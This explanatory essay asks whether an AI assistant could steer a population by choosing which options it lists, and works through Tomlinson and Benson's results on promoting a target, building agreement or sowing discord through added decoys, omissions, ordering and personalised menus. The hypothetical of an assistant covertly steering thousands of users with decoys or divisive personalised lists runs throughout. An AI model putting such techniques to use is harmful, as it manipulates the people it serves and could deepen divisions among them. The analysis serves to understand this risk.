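# Can an AI assistant steer a population by choosing which options people see?

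## Influence through the options people are shown

Choice-set control is influence over people through the options they see. Shops exercise it when they stock a shelf, and AI assistants do so whenever someone asks them for a recommendation. Suppose a city is consulting its residents about transport, and many thousands of them ask the same assistant which policy to support. The assistant gives each of them a short list: a congestion charge, more bus lanes, perhaps cheaper parking at suburban stations. People who ask it which book to buy get three or four titles. They can all look elsewhere, but they may never think of a policy or book that isn't listed. Someone with a stake in the outcome could use those lists to win support for one policy, bring residents into agreement, or divide them.

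*Choice Architecture* (Thaler, Sunstein and Balz, 2012) uses "choice architect" for anyone who creates the environment in which other people decide. *Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations* (Malthouse, Lee and colleagues, 2026) extends the term to language models but qualifies it. Retailers, search engines and conventional recommender systems select from existing stock, web pages or catalogues, whereas a language model can write a new list for each request, and the company that built it may not have chosen any of the names that appear. Because there is no fixed list to inspect, an outsider has to ask the model many times and count how often it recommends each option.

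### Three aims

A choice set is the set of options a person sees and chooses from on one occasion. In *Choice Set Optimization Under Discrete Choice Models of Group Decisions*, Tomlinson and Benson (2020) formulated influencing a population through choice sets as a mathematical problem. Everyone starts with the same base options, and the influencer can add options from a fixed pool. In one example, the base options for commuters in and around San Francisco are driving alone and taking transit, and the pool includes cycling, walking and carpooling. The added options matter only for how they affect people's preferences for the base options.

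Promotion means choosing one base option as the target and maximising the number of people whose favourite base option it is. A person's favourite is the base option they are most likely to choose, even if they are more likely to choose an added option. For example, if transit is the target and cycling is an added option, a commuter who now mostly cycles still counts as a success if they take transit more often than they drive.

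Agreement and disagreement both rest on a single measure. For every pair of people and every base option, take the gap between the two people's probabilities of choosing that option, then add up all the gaps:

D = Σ |Pr(a chooses x) − Pr(b chooses x)|, summed over all pairs of people a, b and all base options x.

If a suburban commuter drives with probability 80% and takes transit with probability 20%, and a city commuter does the reverse, their probabilities differ by 0.6 for each option. D is therefore 1.2, on a scale that runs from 0 to 2 for two people. An influencer who wants agreement looks for the added options that make D as small as possible, and one who wants disagreement looks for those that make it as large as possible. Tomlinson and Benson have in mind consensus-building in the first case and an adversary sowing discord in the second, though they note that someone might also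 want more disagreement for a good reason, such as increasing the diversity of preferences. A "person" in the model can represent a segment of the population, since most datasets record too few choices per individual to learn much about any one of them.

### Adding, removing, ordering, describing

Tomlinson and Benson's influencer can only add options. An assistant that writes a list of books also has other powers, and people discussing AI influence often don't distinguish between these different powers.

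An AI assistant can remove options or never mention them. An influencer who can remove the original options can promote any target by deleting its rivals, without calculating anything or knowing what anyone prefers. Results about adding options therefore offer no assurance against steering by omission.

An AI assistant can also influence choices by changing the order of the options. Thaler and colleagues open with a hypothetical director of school catering who finds that children eat more of a food when it is at the beginning or end of the line, or at eye level, than when it is elsewhere. The arrangement changes what they eat without removing any dish. A default, the option a person gets by doing nothing, similarly favors one option without removing the others.

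An assistant can also influence people by how it describes the options. *Beyond nudges* (Johnson, Shu and colleagues, 2012) divides the tools of choice architecture into those that settle what to present and those that settle how to present it, and description belongs to the second group. An assistant that puts bus lanes on its list has added an option. If it calls them "the proven way to cut journey times", it is also using description to promote them, and if it argues back when a resident raises doubts, it goes further still. The discussion below distinguishes placement, which is promoting an option by its position or inclusion alone, with neutral description, from active persuasion, which is arguing for it in conversation. Here "neutral" means only that the wording favours no option. Johnson and colleagues hold that "there is no neutral architecture", because any list must have some length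 and order.

Any of these powers can be used on a common menu, which shows everybody the same options, or on a personalised menu, which varies them from person to person. Tomlinson and Benson assume a common menu, so an added option that moves suburban drivers the way the influencer wants may move city residents the opposite way, and the influencer has to accept the net result. With a personalised menu, the influencer can show each group different options. Websites have long personalised in simple ways (Johnson and colleagues mention pages that change language with the visitor's country), but an assistant can do much more, because people tell it their goals, budgets and constraints. Malthouse and colleagues separate requests that name only a product category from requests that spell out a need. A request of the first kind, such as "Recommend a cordless drill", gets something close to a common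 menu, though the same model can answer the same words with a different list the next time.

### What an added option does to the others

To say what a menu will do, one needs a model of how people choose. The standard one is the multinomial logit. Each option has a weight for each person, and the person chooses an option with probability equal to its weight divided by the total weight of everything on the menu:

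Pr(x) = w(x) / (sum of w(y) over all options y shown).

If the car has weight 4 for the suburban commuter and transit has weight 1, the commuter drives with probability 4/5 and takes transit with probability 1/5. Each probability is the option's weight divided by the sum of the weights, and the weight is e raised to the power of the option's utility. This formula follows from a model in which the commuter adds random noise from a Gumbel (extreme value) distribution to each option's utility and takes the option with the highest total. According to the textbook *Discrete Choice Methods with Simulation* (2009), Daniel McFadden completed the analysis in 1974 by showing that the formula also implies this distribution.

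Adding cycling, with weight 5, raises the total weight from 5 to 10. The car's probability falls from 80% to 40%, transit's falls from 20% to 10%, and cycling gets the other 50%. The ratio between the car and transit is still 4 to 1, and it would be the same whatever option was added. In the multinomial logit, the relative odds of two options do not depend on which other options are available, because both probabilities have the same denominator. This property is called the independence of irrelevant alternatives.

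An influencer who can only add options therefore cannot make transit the favourite of a suburban commuter who prefers the car. Added options can still bring people's choices closer together or push them apart. Suppose the city commuter, whose weights are 1 for the car and 4 for transit, is also offered cycling, again with weight 5. That commuter's probabilities fall to 10% for the car and 40% for transit, against 40% and 10% for the suburban commuter. Both gaps are now 0.3, so D has dropped from 1.2 to 0.6, although each commuter's preference between the car and transit is unchanged. Now suppose two suburban commuters are identical except that only one of them would ever cycle. Without the bicycle, D is 0. With it, one chooses the car and transit at 80% and 20% and the other at 40% and 10%, so D rises to 0.5.

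People do not always choose as the multinomial logit model predicts. *Discussion of modeling assumptions*, a set of notes on discrete choice theory, gives the usual counterexample. A traveller is equally likely to go by car or by a blue bus, and an operator then adds a red bus with exactly the same service. The model predicts that the traveller will choose each of the three options a third of the time, so the chance of driving falls from a half to a third. A traveller indifferent to colour would more plausibly still drive half the time and split the other half between the buses.

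An influencer is more interested in cases where the presence of a third option changes which of the other two a person prefers. This change is called a context effect. Two kinds come up often.

A decoy is an option added to make a similar but better one look good. Huber, Payne and Puto (1982), in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*, illustrate it with six-packs of beer. One costs $1.80 and has a quality rating of 50 out of 100, and the other costs $2.60 and has a rating of 70. Neither is better on both counts, so the choice depends on how much quality matters to the buyer. The decoy is a third beer at $1.80 with a rating of 40. It is clearly worse than the first beer, which has a higher rating at the same price, but not clearly worse than the second, which costs more. Hardly anyone should want the decoy, but it is meant to shift buyers to the $1.80 beer rated 50. Huber and colleagues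 suggest several ways it might do so. It gives an undecided buyer one easy comparison, which favors that beer. It also widens the range of quality on offer from 20 points to 30, which may make the more expensive beer's 20-point lead seem smaller. A decoy that works violates what Huber and colleagues call regularity, a weaker rule than the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Under regularity, adding an option should never raise the probability of choosing one that was already there.

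A compromise effect occurs when an option becomes more appealing because a new, more extreme option makes it the middle choice. Simonson (1989), in *Choice Based on Reasons*, starts with two brands, each better on one attribute, and adds a third that goes further along the same trade-off but need not be inferior to either. For example, adding a very good $40 bottle of wine to a choice between a $10 and a $20 bottle makes the $20 one the moderate option. Simonson argues that people who are unsure of their preferences look for a choice they can justify, and the middle one is easy to justify. The $20 bottle should therefore gain relative to the $10 one, though its total share could still fall because some of its buyers may switch to the $40 bottle. Someone could do the same with a list of policies, adding a ban on cars in the city centre to make a congestion charge look moderate.

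Experiments are needed to show how often such effects occur outside examples like these. Formally, an influencer whose only power is to add options can promote an option only through these effects.

### Three meanings of "easier"

Tomlinson and Benson proved that promotion can be easier than agreement or disagreement "in a computational complexity sense", meaning that finding the best menu can take less computation. This does not imply that the same effort produces a larger effect, or that the influencer needs less knowledge of people or less control over what they see.

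The computational sense depends on the idea of NP-hardness. An influencer with 22 possible additions has about 4 million menus to choose from, since each addition is either in or out, and one with 100 has about 10^30. Large numbers alone do not make a problem hard, because there may be a shortcut. But no known method solves every instance of an NP-hard problem exactly in a time that grows only polynomially with its size, meaning like the square or the cube of the number of options rather than doubling with each new one. Such a method for any one NP-hard problem would yield methods for a huge family of other problems that have resisted decades of effort. The simplest example is subset sum, where the task is to decide whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a given target. In the list 14, 23, 31, 47 and 58, for instance, 14, 31 and 47 add up to 92. Trying every combination works for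 five numbers, but no known procedure is sure to finish in reasonable time for five hundred. NP-hardness concerns solving every instance exactly, so many instances can still be easy, and a menu almost as good as the best one may be quick to find.

Under the multinomial logit model, promotion is the easiest of an influencer's three aims to optimise but the only one they cannot advance. No menu changes which options people favour, so every menu is equally good for promotion and finding the best one takes no computation.

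Effect sizes are also hard to compare across aims because the aims have no common unit. Promotion is measured in people, while D is a sum of differences in probability, and it is not obvious how many people switching to the bus are equivalent to a fall of 0.1 in D. Any claim that one aim gives more influence for the same effort depends on such a conversion, even if it is unstated.

Tomlinson and Benson note that all the problems they study require data on people's past choices and the ability to change what people see. Someone with both "already has significant power to influence choosers", they write, and hardly needs the optimal menu. An assistant with a large user base controls which options it lists, and it learns about preferences from the conversation itself. Some aims may require more knowledge than others. To promote a book, it might be enough to know whether listing another title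 beside it helps or hurts it, but bringing two groups together would also require knowing what each group prefers and how strongly each will react.

### Choices, opinions and feelings

The three aims concern the probability that people choose a given option, whereas worries about AI and public debate usually concern changes in people's opinions. A resident who ticks the congestion charge because it was the moderate item on a list of three may still think what they thought before about whether drivers should pay. If their opinion had changed, one would expect the change to show up when they faced another list, or none.

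The spread of opinions is a property of the group. Suppose three residents rate the charge at 4, 5 and 6 out of 10. If all three ratings rise by two points, the spread stays the same even though every opinion has changed. If the ratings become 1, 5 and 9, the average is still 5 but the residents are much further apart. *Understanding Polarization*, by Bramson, Grim and colleagues, distinguishes nine phenomena that researchers might call polarization. Tomlinson and Benson's D measures the spread of choices, which can have little to do with opinion. The disagreement between the commuters above halved because both took up cycling half the time, though neither thought any better of the other's way of getting to work.

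Affective polarization is the gap between how warmly people feel toward their own political side and toward the other, a definition close to the one in *Affective Polarization in the American Public* (Druckman and Levy, 2021). Someone who rates their own party at 80 degrees of warmth out of 100 and the opposing party at 20 has a gap of 60. *The Origins and Consequences of Affective Polarization in the United States* (Iyengar, Lelkes and colleagues, 2019) describes a growing dislike and distrust between ordinary Democrats and Republicans, and distinguishes it from disagreement over issues. The gap can widen while policy views stay the same, so *Mass Polarization across Time and Space* (Mehlhaff, 2025) estimates ideological and affective polarization separately. An assistant could in principle nudge a city's residents toward one transport policy and also leave them angrier with each other.

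The claim that promotion is easier than bringing people together or driving them apart is several claims, depending on what "easier" means and whether the aim is to change a choice, an opinion, a spread of opinions or a feeling. The rest of the text tests the claim in each sense, starting with computation and choices, where there is a proof.

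## The theorem that promotion can be easier to compute

Tomlinson and Benson treat the three aims as optimisation problems in which the influencer knows everyone's preferences exactly. For agreement and disagreement, a menu's score is D, computed with the added options included. For promotion, the score is the number of people whose favourite base option is the target. Someone who is equally likely to choose the target and a rival does not count.

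All three problems are NP-hard under each of the context-effect models that Tomlinson and Benson study. But some restrictions on those models make promotion easy and leave agreement and disagreement NP-hard. They could find no meaningful restriction on these models that makes agreement and disagreement easy. So promotion can be easier than the other two problems, and how much that matters depends on the restrictions.

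### Three models in which a third option matters

Under the multinomial logit, adding options never changes which base option a person prefers, so promotion can only have an effect in models that allow context effects. Tomlinson and Benson use three such models.

*Discovering Context Effects from Raw Choice Data* (Seshadri, Peysakhovich and Ugander, 2019) introduced the context-dependent utility model. In this model, each option on the menu raises or lowers the utility of every other option by an amount that Tomlinson and Benson call a pull. For example, a diner may like the ribeye less, relative to the fish, when filet mignon is also on the menu. An option's total utility includes the pulls from all the other options, and the usual logit formula turns these totals into the probability of choosing each option.

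In the nested logit, people sort options into a tree of categories and choose one branch at a time. The diner first chooses vegetarian, fish or steak, then picks a dish, so a new steak competes mainly with the other steaks. In the version Tomlinson and Benson analyse, each category has a fixed weight, so adding more steaks doesn't make the diner more likely to choose steak.

Elimination by aspects, which the psychologist Amos Tversky proposed in 1972, treats an option as a bundle of properties, or aspects. The chooser picks an aspect at random, with more important aspects more likely to come up, discards every option that lacks it, and repeats until one option remains. A diner might rule out the expensive dishes, then those with meat, then those without pasta, and end up with mushroom ravioli.

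Each of these models contains the multinomial logit as a special case. The multinomial logit results when every pull is zero, when the tree has no categories, or when each option has only one aspect and no other option shares it. Any problem that is hard under the multinomial logit is therefore hard under all of them.

### Why agreement and disagreement are hard

Agreement is NP-hard even under the multinomial logit, with only two people and two base options, and even if both people value every added option identically. The proof uses Partition, the problem of deciding whether a list of whole numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums. Tomlinson and Benson turn any such list into a menu problem whose best solution reveals an equal split if there is one. A fast method for finding the best menu in every case would therefore also give a fast method for Partition, and nobody knows of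 one.

Take the list 3, 5, 6 and 8. It adds up to 22, so each group has to add up to 11. Call that half-sum t. The influencer's pool has one option for each number, and the number is the option's weight for both people, Ana and Ben. There are two base options, x and y. Ana gives each of them weight t, while Ben gives x weight 3t and y weight 2t. If the added options have total weight s, then

D = |t/(2t + s) − 3t/(5t + s)| + |t/(2t + s) − 2t/(5t + s)|.

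| Total added weight | Ana chooses x, y | Ben chooses x, y | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0%, 50.0% | 60.0%, 40.0% | 0.200 |
| t | 33.3%, 33.3% | 50.0%, 33.3% | 0.167 |
| 2t | 25.0%, 25.0% | 42.9%, 28.6% | 0.214 |

Added options draw Ana away from x and y faster than they draw Ben away, because her base options weigh 2t in total and his weigh 5t. She starts out more likely than Ben to choose y. As the added weight s grows, her probability of choosing y falls toward his, and at s = t they both choose it a third of the time. Their gap on x grows throughout, but up to t it grows more slowly than the gap on y shrinks, so D, which simplifies to t/(5t + s), falls. Beyond t, Ana is less likely than Ben to choose y, and both gaps grow, so D rises until s reaches 2t, the weight of the whole pool.

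The best menu therefore has a total weight of exactly 11, which the influencer can reach by adding 5 and 6 or 3 and 8. The hard part is finding the exact optimum, but in this example the influencer does almost as well by adding 3 and 6, which gives a total of 9 and a D of 0.172 instead of 0.167.

The example for Disagreement is even smaller, with two people and a single base option. The weights come from a subset sum problem with target t. Ana gives the base option weight 2t and Ben gives it t/2. With nothing added, both always choose it, so D is 0. With added weight t, Ana chooses it two thirds of the time and Ben one third, so D is 0.333. With added weight 2t, Ana chooses it half the time and Ben a fifth, so D falls to 0.300. An influencer who wants the two as far apart as possible must again make the added weights total exactly t. Adding less brings both people closer to always choosing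 the base option, and adding more brings both closer to never choosing it.

### Promotion is hard in general too

Under the context-dependent utility model, promotion is NP-hard even with just one person and three base options. The subset sum example from the previous section, with the numbers 14, 23, 31, 47 and 58 and a target of 92, illustrates why. Before the influencer adds anything, the option to promote has utility 1, a strong rival has utility 92, and a weak rival has utility −92. Each number in the list becomes an option that the influencer can add but nobody would ever choose. Adding it only raises the promoted option's utility by that number and the weak rival's by twice that number, leaving the strong rival's unchanged.

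If the influencer adds the decoys 14, 31 and 47, which total 92, the promoted option rises to 93 and beats both rivals, which are at 92. With 31 and 58, which total 89, it reaches only 90 and loses to the strong rival. With 14, 23 and 58, which total 95, it reaches 96 but loses to the weak rival, which reaches 98. Because the decoys help the weak rival as well as the promoted option, the promoted option wins only if the decoys total exactly 92.

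Tomlinson and Benson call this a "Goldilocks strategy" and also use it for the other two models, where the conflict is between two people. Suppose an influencer wants to promote transit over driving, and two commuters disagree about how to classify carpools. One groups them with driving, and the other groups them with buses and trains. Under the nested logit, adding carpools makes the first commuter less likely to choose the car and the second less likely to choose transit. The influencer has to add enough carpools to win over the commuter who prefers the car without losing the one who already prefers transit. The proof for elimination by aspects has the same structure. Each added option shares one aspect with the target and another with its rival, and the two people care about different aspects.

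Under the context-dependent model, the problem is easy with one person and two base options. Adding either a third base option or a second person whose pulls differ from the first person's makes it NP-hard.

### Adding everything that helps

The restrictions that make promotion easy remove these conflicts.

Under the context-dependent utility model, promotion is easy to compute if there are only two base options and each added option has the same effects on everyone, even if people's initial preferences differ widely. Suppose the base options are a congestion charge, which the influencer wants to promote, and more bus lanes. One addition raises the utility of the charge relative to bus lanes by 0.5 for every resident, another raises it by 0.3, and a third lowers it by 0.4. The influencer adds the first two and leaves out the third. This moves everyone's relative preference 0.8 toward the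 charge, which is the most any menu can achieve. Residents who preferred bus lanes by less than 0.8 switch to the charge, and nobody switches the other way.

Under the nested logit, promotion is easy to compute if everyone sorts the options into the same tree, even if they disagree about how good each option or category is. If every commuter regards a carpool as a way of driving, adding one takes choices from the car and none from transit. An express bus in the same category as transit would take choices from transit for everyone. To promote a target, the influencer follows the tree down to it, leaves out any option that would compete with it or open a new category at a branching along the way, and adds all the rest.

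For elimination by aspects, the condition is that no added option shares aspects with both the target and one of its rivals. A taxi could break this condition, since it goes door to door like a car and is driven by someone else like a bus. A motorcycle might share only "private vehicle" with the car and nothing with transit. When a commuter picks "private vehicle" as the deciding aspect, they may now choose the motorcycle instead of the car, and transit loses nothing. The influencer adds every option that overlaps with a rival and none that overlaps with the target.

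Under each restriction, whether adding an option helps the target doesn't depend on who is choosing or what else is on the menu. The influencer can therefore check the options one at a time, so a pool of a hundred needs about a hundred checks instead of a search through 10^30 menus. This shortcut doesn't work for agreement, because an option's effect on D can depend on what else the influencer has added. In the example with Ana and Ben, adding the option with weight 3 lowers D if the influencer has already added the option with weight 8, but raises it if they have added the options with weights 5 and 6.

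The restrictions don't make agreement or disagreement easier, because they all still allow the multinomial logit. We get that model when all pulls are zero, and therefore the same for everybody, when the tree has no categories, so everybody can share it, or when each option has one unique aspect, so options never overlap. The examples with Ana and Ben also have at most two base options, so they satisfy every condition, and agreement and disagreement are already hard in them.

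For the context-dependent model, the shortcut of adding every option that helps the target on its own also relies on the options' effects adding together. *DeepHalo* (2026), which presents a neural-network model of choice, separates the effect that one option has on another from the joint effects of pairs and larger groups. The context-dependent model includes only the effects of single options. If pairs also have joint effects, two options that each help the target may hurt it together, so the shortcut is no longer guaranteed to find the best set.

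### When agreement is easy

Agreement and disagreement also become easy under the multinomial logit if the conditions are strict enough. Tomlinson and Benson define a person's stubbornness as the total weight of the base options for that person, after putting everyone's utilities on a common scale. The higher the total, the less an added option of a given weight changes the person's probabilities. If everyone is equally stubborn and everyone values the added options identically, the gap between two people on any base option is

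|w_a(x) − w_b(x)| / (σ + s),

where w_a(x) and w_b(x) are the weights they give the option, σ is their shared stubbornness and s is the total weight of the additions. The numerator is fixed and the denominator grows with every addition. To get agreement, the influencer adds the entire pool, and to get disagreement, they add nothing.

The suburban and city commuters from the previous section meet these conditions. For both, the weights of the car and transit add up to 5 and cycling has weight 5, which is why adding cycling halved D. Ana and Ben do not meet the conditions, since their base options weigh 2t and 5t. Tomlinson and Benson consider the restriction "too strong to be of practical value", but it shows that the difficulty arises because people whose choices shift at different rates can overshoot one another.

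### Finding a menu that is almost the best

Since the exact optimum may be infeasible to compute, Tomlinson and Benson give an algorithm that finds a menu whose D is within any chosen error ε of the best possible. It adapts a standard method for subset sum. Under the multinomial logit, the added options affect a person's choices among the base options only through their total weight for that person. Two menus with nearly the same totals for everyone therefore have nearly the same D, so the algorithm needs to keep only one of them.

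The algorithm stores menus in a grid with one dimension for each person. Along each dimension, the cells cover ranges of total weight that grow by a constant factor. With a factor of 1.1, for example, totals of 100 and 105 fall in the same cell and a total of 110 falls in the next. The algorithm starts with the empty menu. For each option in the pool, it copies every stored menu, adds the option to the copy, and stores the copy unless its cell already holds a menu. After the last option, it computes D for each stored menu and returns the best. For disagreement, it returns the menu with the largest D. Rounding errors build up as the algorithm adds options, so a larger pool or a smaller ε requires narrower cells.

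For a fixed number of people, the running time grows polynomially with the size of the pool, the number of base options and 1/ε. Doubling a pool from 20 options to 40 multiplies the number of possible menus by about a million, but with two people the algorithm's worst-case bound rises only about eightfold. The running time is exponential in the number of people, because each person adds a dimension to the grid. With 100 cells per dimension, the grid has 10,000 cells for two people and 10^20 for ten. Since a "person" in the model can be a whole segment of the population, this mainly limits how finely an influencer can divide the population, not how many individuals it contains. If everyone values the added options identically, however, a single dimension is enough.

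The algorithm also works for the nested logit with the same guarantee, but trees with many levels require much narrower cells. For the context-dependent model, it needs a dimension for every combination of person and base option, and the guarantee holds only if the added options do not affect each other. Tomlinson and Benson leave elimination by aspects to future work.

The guarantee for promotion is weaker than it may sound, because the algorithm counts near-favourites. The target is a person's near-favourite if its probability is within ε of the highest among the base options. The algorithm finds a menu that makes the target a near-favourite for at least as many people as the best menu makes it a true favourite. In principle, the target could come a close second for all of those people, in which case the menu would not promote it to anyone under the strict definition. This hardly matters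 if the influencer only cares how often people choose the target.

Tomlinson and Benson also rewrite the agreement and disagreement problems under the multinomial logit as a mixed-integer program, a standard form that commercial optimisation software can handle. This approach isn't guaranteed to run in polynomial time, but in their tests it did about as well as the grid algorithm and ran roughly 12 times faster on one dataset and 240 times faster on another. It doesn't extend easily to promotion or to models with context effects.

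### Commuters, insurance buyers and online shoppers

They tried the algorithms on three datasets, splitting the people in each into two segments and fitting choice models to them.

| Dataset | Options | Recorded choices | Distinct choice sets | Segments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco commuting | 6 | 5,029 | 12 | Living in the core of San Francisco or Berkeley, or elsewhere (16% and 84%) |
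| Allstate insurance | 24 | 97,009 | 2,697 | Homeowners and others (45% and 55%) |
| Yoochoose shopping | 41 | 90,493 | 1,567 | Earlier and later purchases (47% and 53%) |

The commuting data come from a survey of how people get to work. The Allstate data record which insurance policies customers viewed and which one they bought, and the Yoochoose data record the product categories that online shoppers browsed and bought from. Tomlinson and Benson used every pair of options in turn as the base options, with all the others as the pool. They compared their algorithm with a greedy method, which keeps adding the option that improves the score most and stops when no addition would improve it.

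Each pair of base options in the commuting data leaves four others that could be added, so there were only 16 menus to check. The greedy method came close to the best menus, with errors in D that totaled at most 0.14 over all 15 pairs for any model and aim. The grid algorithm always found the best menu, but with so few options it ended up searching every menu. When the base options were driving alone and transit, the best menu for agreement under the context-dependent model added cycling and walking, which led both segments to drive less and take transit less. The greedy method added only carpooling, which had a weaker effect.

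The greedy method can do much worse than this. Tomlinson and Benson construct a case with two people and two possible additions, each very attractive to one person and nearly worthless to the other. Adding either one alone raises D, so the greedy method adds nothing and leaves D at 0.995, whereas adding both lowers it to about 0.001. D is a flawed measure of agreement here, because it is low when neither person chooses a base option any more, even though the two almost always choose different things.

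On Allstate (22 options) and Yoochoose (39 options), the grid algorithm had a better average score than the greedy method for both agreement and disagreement, while examining a small fraction of the possible menus. Its median score was not better in one case, disagreement among Yoochoose shoppers under the context-dependent model. The greedy method was far quicker, accounting for five seconds of experiments that ran for about half an hour on Allstate and two hours on Yoochoose.

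Tomlinson and Benson tested promotion only on Allstate, under the context-dependent model. For each of the 276 pairs of policies, they tried to make the less popular one the favourite. No menu could do this for about 9% of the pairs, which left 252. The greedy method failed on 37% of those. The grid algorithm succeeded on all 252 at error settings up to ε = 32, and failed on between 2 and 26 of them at higher settings. Two probabilities can't differ by more than 1, so the theoretical guarantee is meaningless at ε = 32, and the algorithm did far better than the theory requires.

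These results don't show that promotion is easier in practice. The two segments' pulls were fitted separately, so the segments may not have had the equal context effects that make promotion easy. The greedy method's 37% failure rate at promotion also isn't comparable to its small errors in D, because promotion either succeeds or fails, while a menu can come close to the best D without reaching it.

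### Are the fitted context effects real?

All of these menus are best according to a fitted model, but nobody showed them to commuters or shoppers. *Choice Set Confounding in Discrete Choice* (Tomlinson, Ugander and Benson, 2021) gives a reason to doubt some of the fitted effects. If people with different preferences see different menus, the differences in their preferences can appear in the model as effects of the menu.

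In the paper's example, a population is choosing pets. Cat people usually see a cat and a dog, dog people usually see a cat, a dog and a fish, and the fish changes nobody's preferences. In the pooled data, people choose the dog 50% of the time without the fish and 70% with it. A model that allows context effects would predict that adding a fish makes dogs more appealing. An influencer who relied on that model would add fish to promote dogs, but this would have no effect.

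Something similar seems to have happened in the San Francisco data. Of the people whose options were driving alone, transit and two kinds of shared ride, 72% drove alone. Among those who also had cycling as an option, 83% did. This difference may reflect who had cycling as an option rather than any effect of adding it, because the researchers who prepared the dataset inferred each person's options from their circumstances. For example, they included walking if the trip was under four miles, and driving if the person had a licence and the household had a car. Tomlinson and colleagues found that context effects significantly improved the model's fit when it left out people's characteristics, but not when it included them (p = 0.08 for commuting and 0.36 for a companion dataset on shopping trips).

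The 2020 experiments divided commuters only by where they lived, so the advice to add cycling and walking may rest partly on context effects that don't exist. Yoochoose shoppers built their own choice sets by browsing, which raises the same concern. In hotel bookings from Expedia, context effects remained significant after the researchers controlled for customers' characteristics, although a further correction for how Expedia selects the hotels it shows weakened the effects of price. None of this affects the theorem, which takes the choice model as given.

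### Later work

No later paper appears to extend the theorem, but Tomlinson and Benson went on to study how to predict context effects from the features of options. In *Learning Interpretable Feature Context Effects in Discrete Choice* (2020), they imagine diners who care more about fast service when the restaurants on offer are cheap and more about the wine list when the restaurants are expensive. Adding an expensive restaurant would then help whichever of the others has the better wine list. A model that learns such effects can estimate how adding an option that has never been offered would change people's choices, as long as its features are known.

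The closest parallel is research on which products a shop should offer to earn the most revenue, where the difficulty of the problem also depends on the choice model. *Assortment optimization under the perception-adjusted Luce model* (2026) deals with shoppers who perceive products in successive levels of priority. It proves that at least one best selection offers, within each level, the products that earn most, down to a cut-off. It also lists models under which the problem is NP-hard, including one with several population segments that each follow a multinomial logit. Promotion takes no computation in that segmented population, so an influencer who wants to make money from the whole menu faces a harder problem than one who only wants a chosen base option to be people's favourite.

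Knowing more about a customer can also make the most profitable menu harder to find. Under the multinomial logit, a shop that knows nothing about a customer's past purchases can compute this menu efficiently. *Estimation, Prediction, and Assortment Optimization for Markov Chain Choice Models* (2026) proves, again by a reduction from Partition, that the problem becomes NP-hard once the shop accounts for a single earlier purchase. The shop can ignore the purchase and solve the easier problem, so the extra knowledge doesn't leave it worse off.

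## Whether the ordering survives a change of model

Tomlinson and Benson's theorem ranks the three aims by how much computation it takes to find the best menu. Ranking them by how much the best menu achieves can give the opposite order. Under the multinomial logit, promotion takes no computation and achieves nothing. Finding the best menu for agreement is NP-hard, but an influencer can often produce some agreement by adding one popular option that draws people away from the base options.

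Adding cycling halved D for the suburban and city commuters only because both made fewer trips by car and transit, so it is doubtful whether the drop deserves to be called agreement. If D covered only the trips they still made by car or transit, it would have stayed at 1.2, and under the multinomial logit no added option could change it. Computing the best options to add for agreement or disagreement would then be trivial, as it is for promotion, because none could advance either aim. Tomlinson and Benson's proofs that these two aims are computationally hard use the multinomial logit, so they depend on a measure that changes when people leave the original options.

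### Two commuters and two decoys

Decoys avoid this complication because they don't draw anyone away from the other options. The following numbers are invented for illustration and don't come from Tomlinson and Benson. The suburban commuter again gives the car weight 4 and transit weight 1, and the city commuter does the reverse. One decoy is a car-hire scheme that is slower and more expensive than driving. Nobody would use it, but offering it multiplies the weight of driving by 5 for both commuters. The other decoy is an overpriced shuttle bus, which does the same for transit.

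| Suburban commuter's menu | City commuter's menu | Suburban commuter drives | City commuter drives | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No decoy | No decoy | 80% | 20% | 1.20 |
| Car decoy | Car decoy | 95% | 56% | 0.79 |
| Transit decoy | Transit decoy | 44% | 5% | 0.79 |
| Both decoys | Both decoys | 80% | 20% | 1.20 |
| Car decoy | Transit decoy | 95% | 5% | 1.81 |
| Transit decoy | Car decoy | 44% | 56% | 0.22 |

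The first four rows show the common menus. The car decoy makes both commuters prefer driving, so promotion succeeds completely, and D falls as a by-product. For an influencer who wants disagreement, no common menu does better than adding nothing.

The last two rows show personalised menus. D rises to 1.81, close to its maximum of 2, if each commuter sees the decoy for the option they already prefer, and falls to 0.22 if each sees the decoy for the other option. This near-agreement is unusual because the two commuters have swapped sides, and the suburban one now slightly prefers transit. Personalising adds nothing to promotion here because the common car decoy already led both commuters to prefer the car. So in this example, personalising helps only with the two aims that the theorem ranks as harder.

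The example also shows how easily the ranking on a common menu can change. Suppose the pool contains many decoys, nobody ever chooses one, and each shifts everyone's relative preference by the same amount. Promotion is easy, as in the theorem, because the influencer adds every decoy that favours the target. But for two people, agreement is easy too. The gap between them is widest when they are equally far on either side of indifference, and it narrows steadily as the decoys push both of them in either direction. The influencer therefore only has to compare two menus, one with all the decoys for driving and the other with all those for transit. Disagreement remains hard if the two people don't start out evenly balanced, because the influencer then has to find decoys whose combined push comes as close as possible to balancing them, which is the subset sum problem again.

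### What personalising does to the computation

A person's favourite depends only on that person's menu, so with personalised menus the influencer can work on promotion one person at a time, without conflicts between people. For example, an influencer promoting transit can show carpools only to the commuter who groups them with driving. Promotion can still be hard, even for a single person with three base options.

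D depends on pairs of people, so the influencer cannot treat each person separately, but maximizing disagreement between two people becomes easy under the multinomial logit. The formula for D implies that the most divisive pair of menus always gives each person either the whole pool or none of it, which leaves four combinations to check. In the earlier example with one base option, the highest D that Ana and Ben reached on a common menu was 0.333. If Ana sees no additions and Ben sees all of them, with the pool again weighing 2t, she always chooses the base option, he chooses it a fifth of the time, and D is 0.8.

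Maximizing agreement is still computationally hard. Suppose Ben finds every added option worthless and chooses x and y half the time each. Ana gives x weight 93, y weight 1, and the added options weights 14, 23, 31, 47 and 58. D is smallest when Ana chooses x exactly half the time, which requires the options added to her menu to have a total weight of 92. To find those options, the influencer has to solve a subset sum problem. Adding options to Ben's menu doesn't help, because it doesn't change his choices. As before, a near miss raises D only slightly. Adding the options with weights 31 and 58, which total 89, gives a D of 0.503 instead of 0.495.

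### Removing options and keeping lists short

If the influencer can remove base options, agreement becomes as trivial as promotion, even on a common menu. Deleting every option but one makes D zero, because everybody chooses what is left. Disagreement can still be hard on a common menu. The example with Ana and Ben has only one base option, so removing it leaves nothing to disagree about and keeping it leaves the original problem. Personalised menus remove this difficulty too, because the influencer can show one person only the car and the other only transit, which makes D equal to 2.

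A limit on the length of the list, as when an assistant names three or four books, matters just as much. With a pool of 100 options, an influencer who can add at most three has only 166,751 menus to choose from instead of about 10^30, and a computer can score them all. For any fixed maximum length, the number of menus grows only polynomially with the size of the pool, so on a common menu the problem is no longer NP-hard for any of the three aims.

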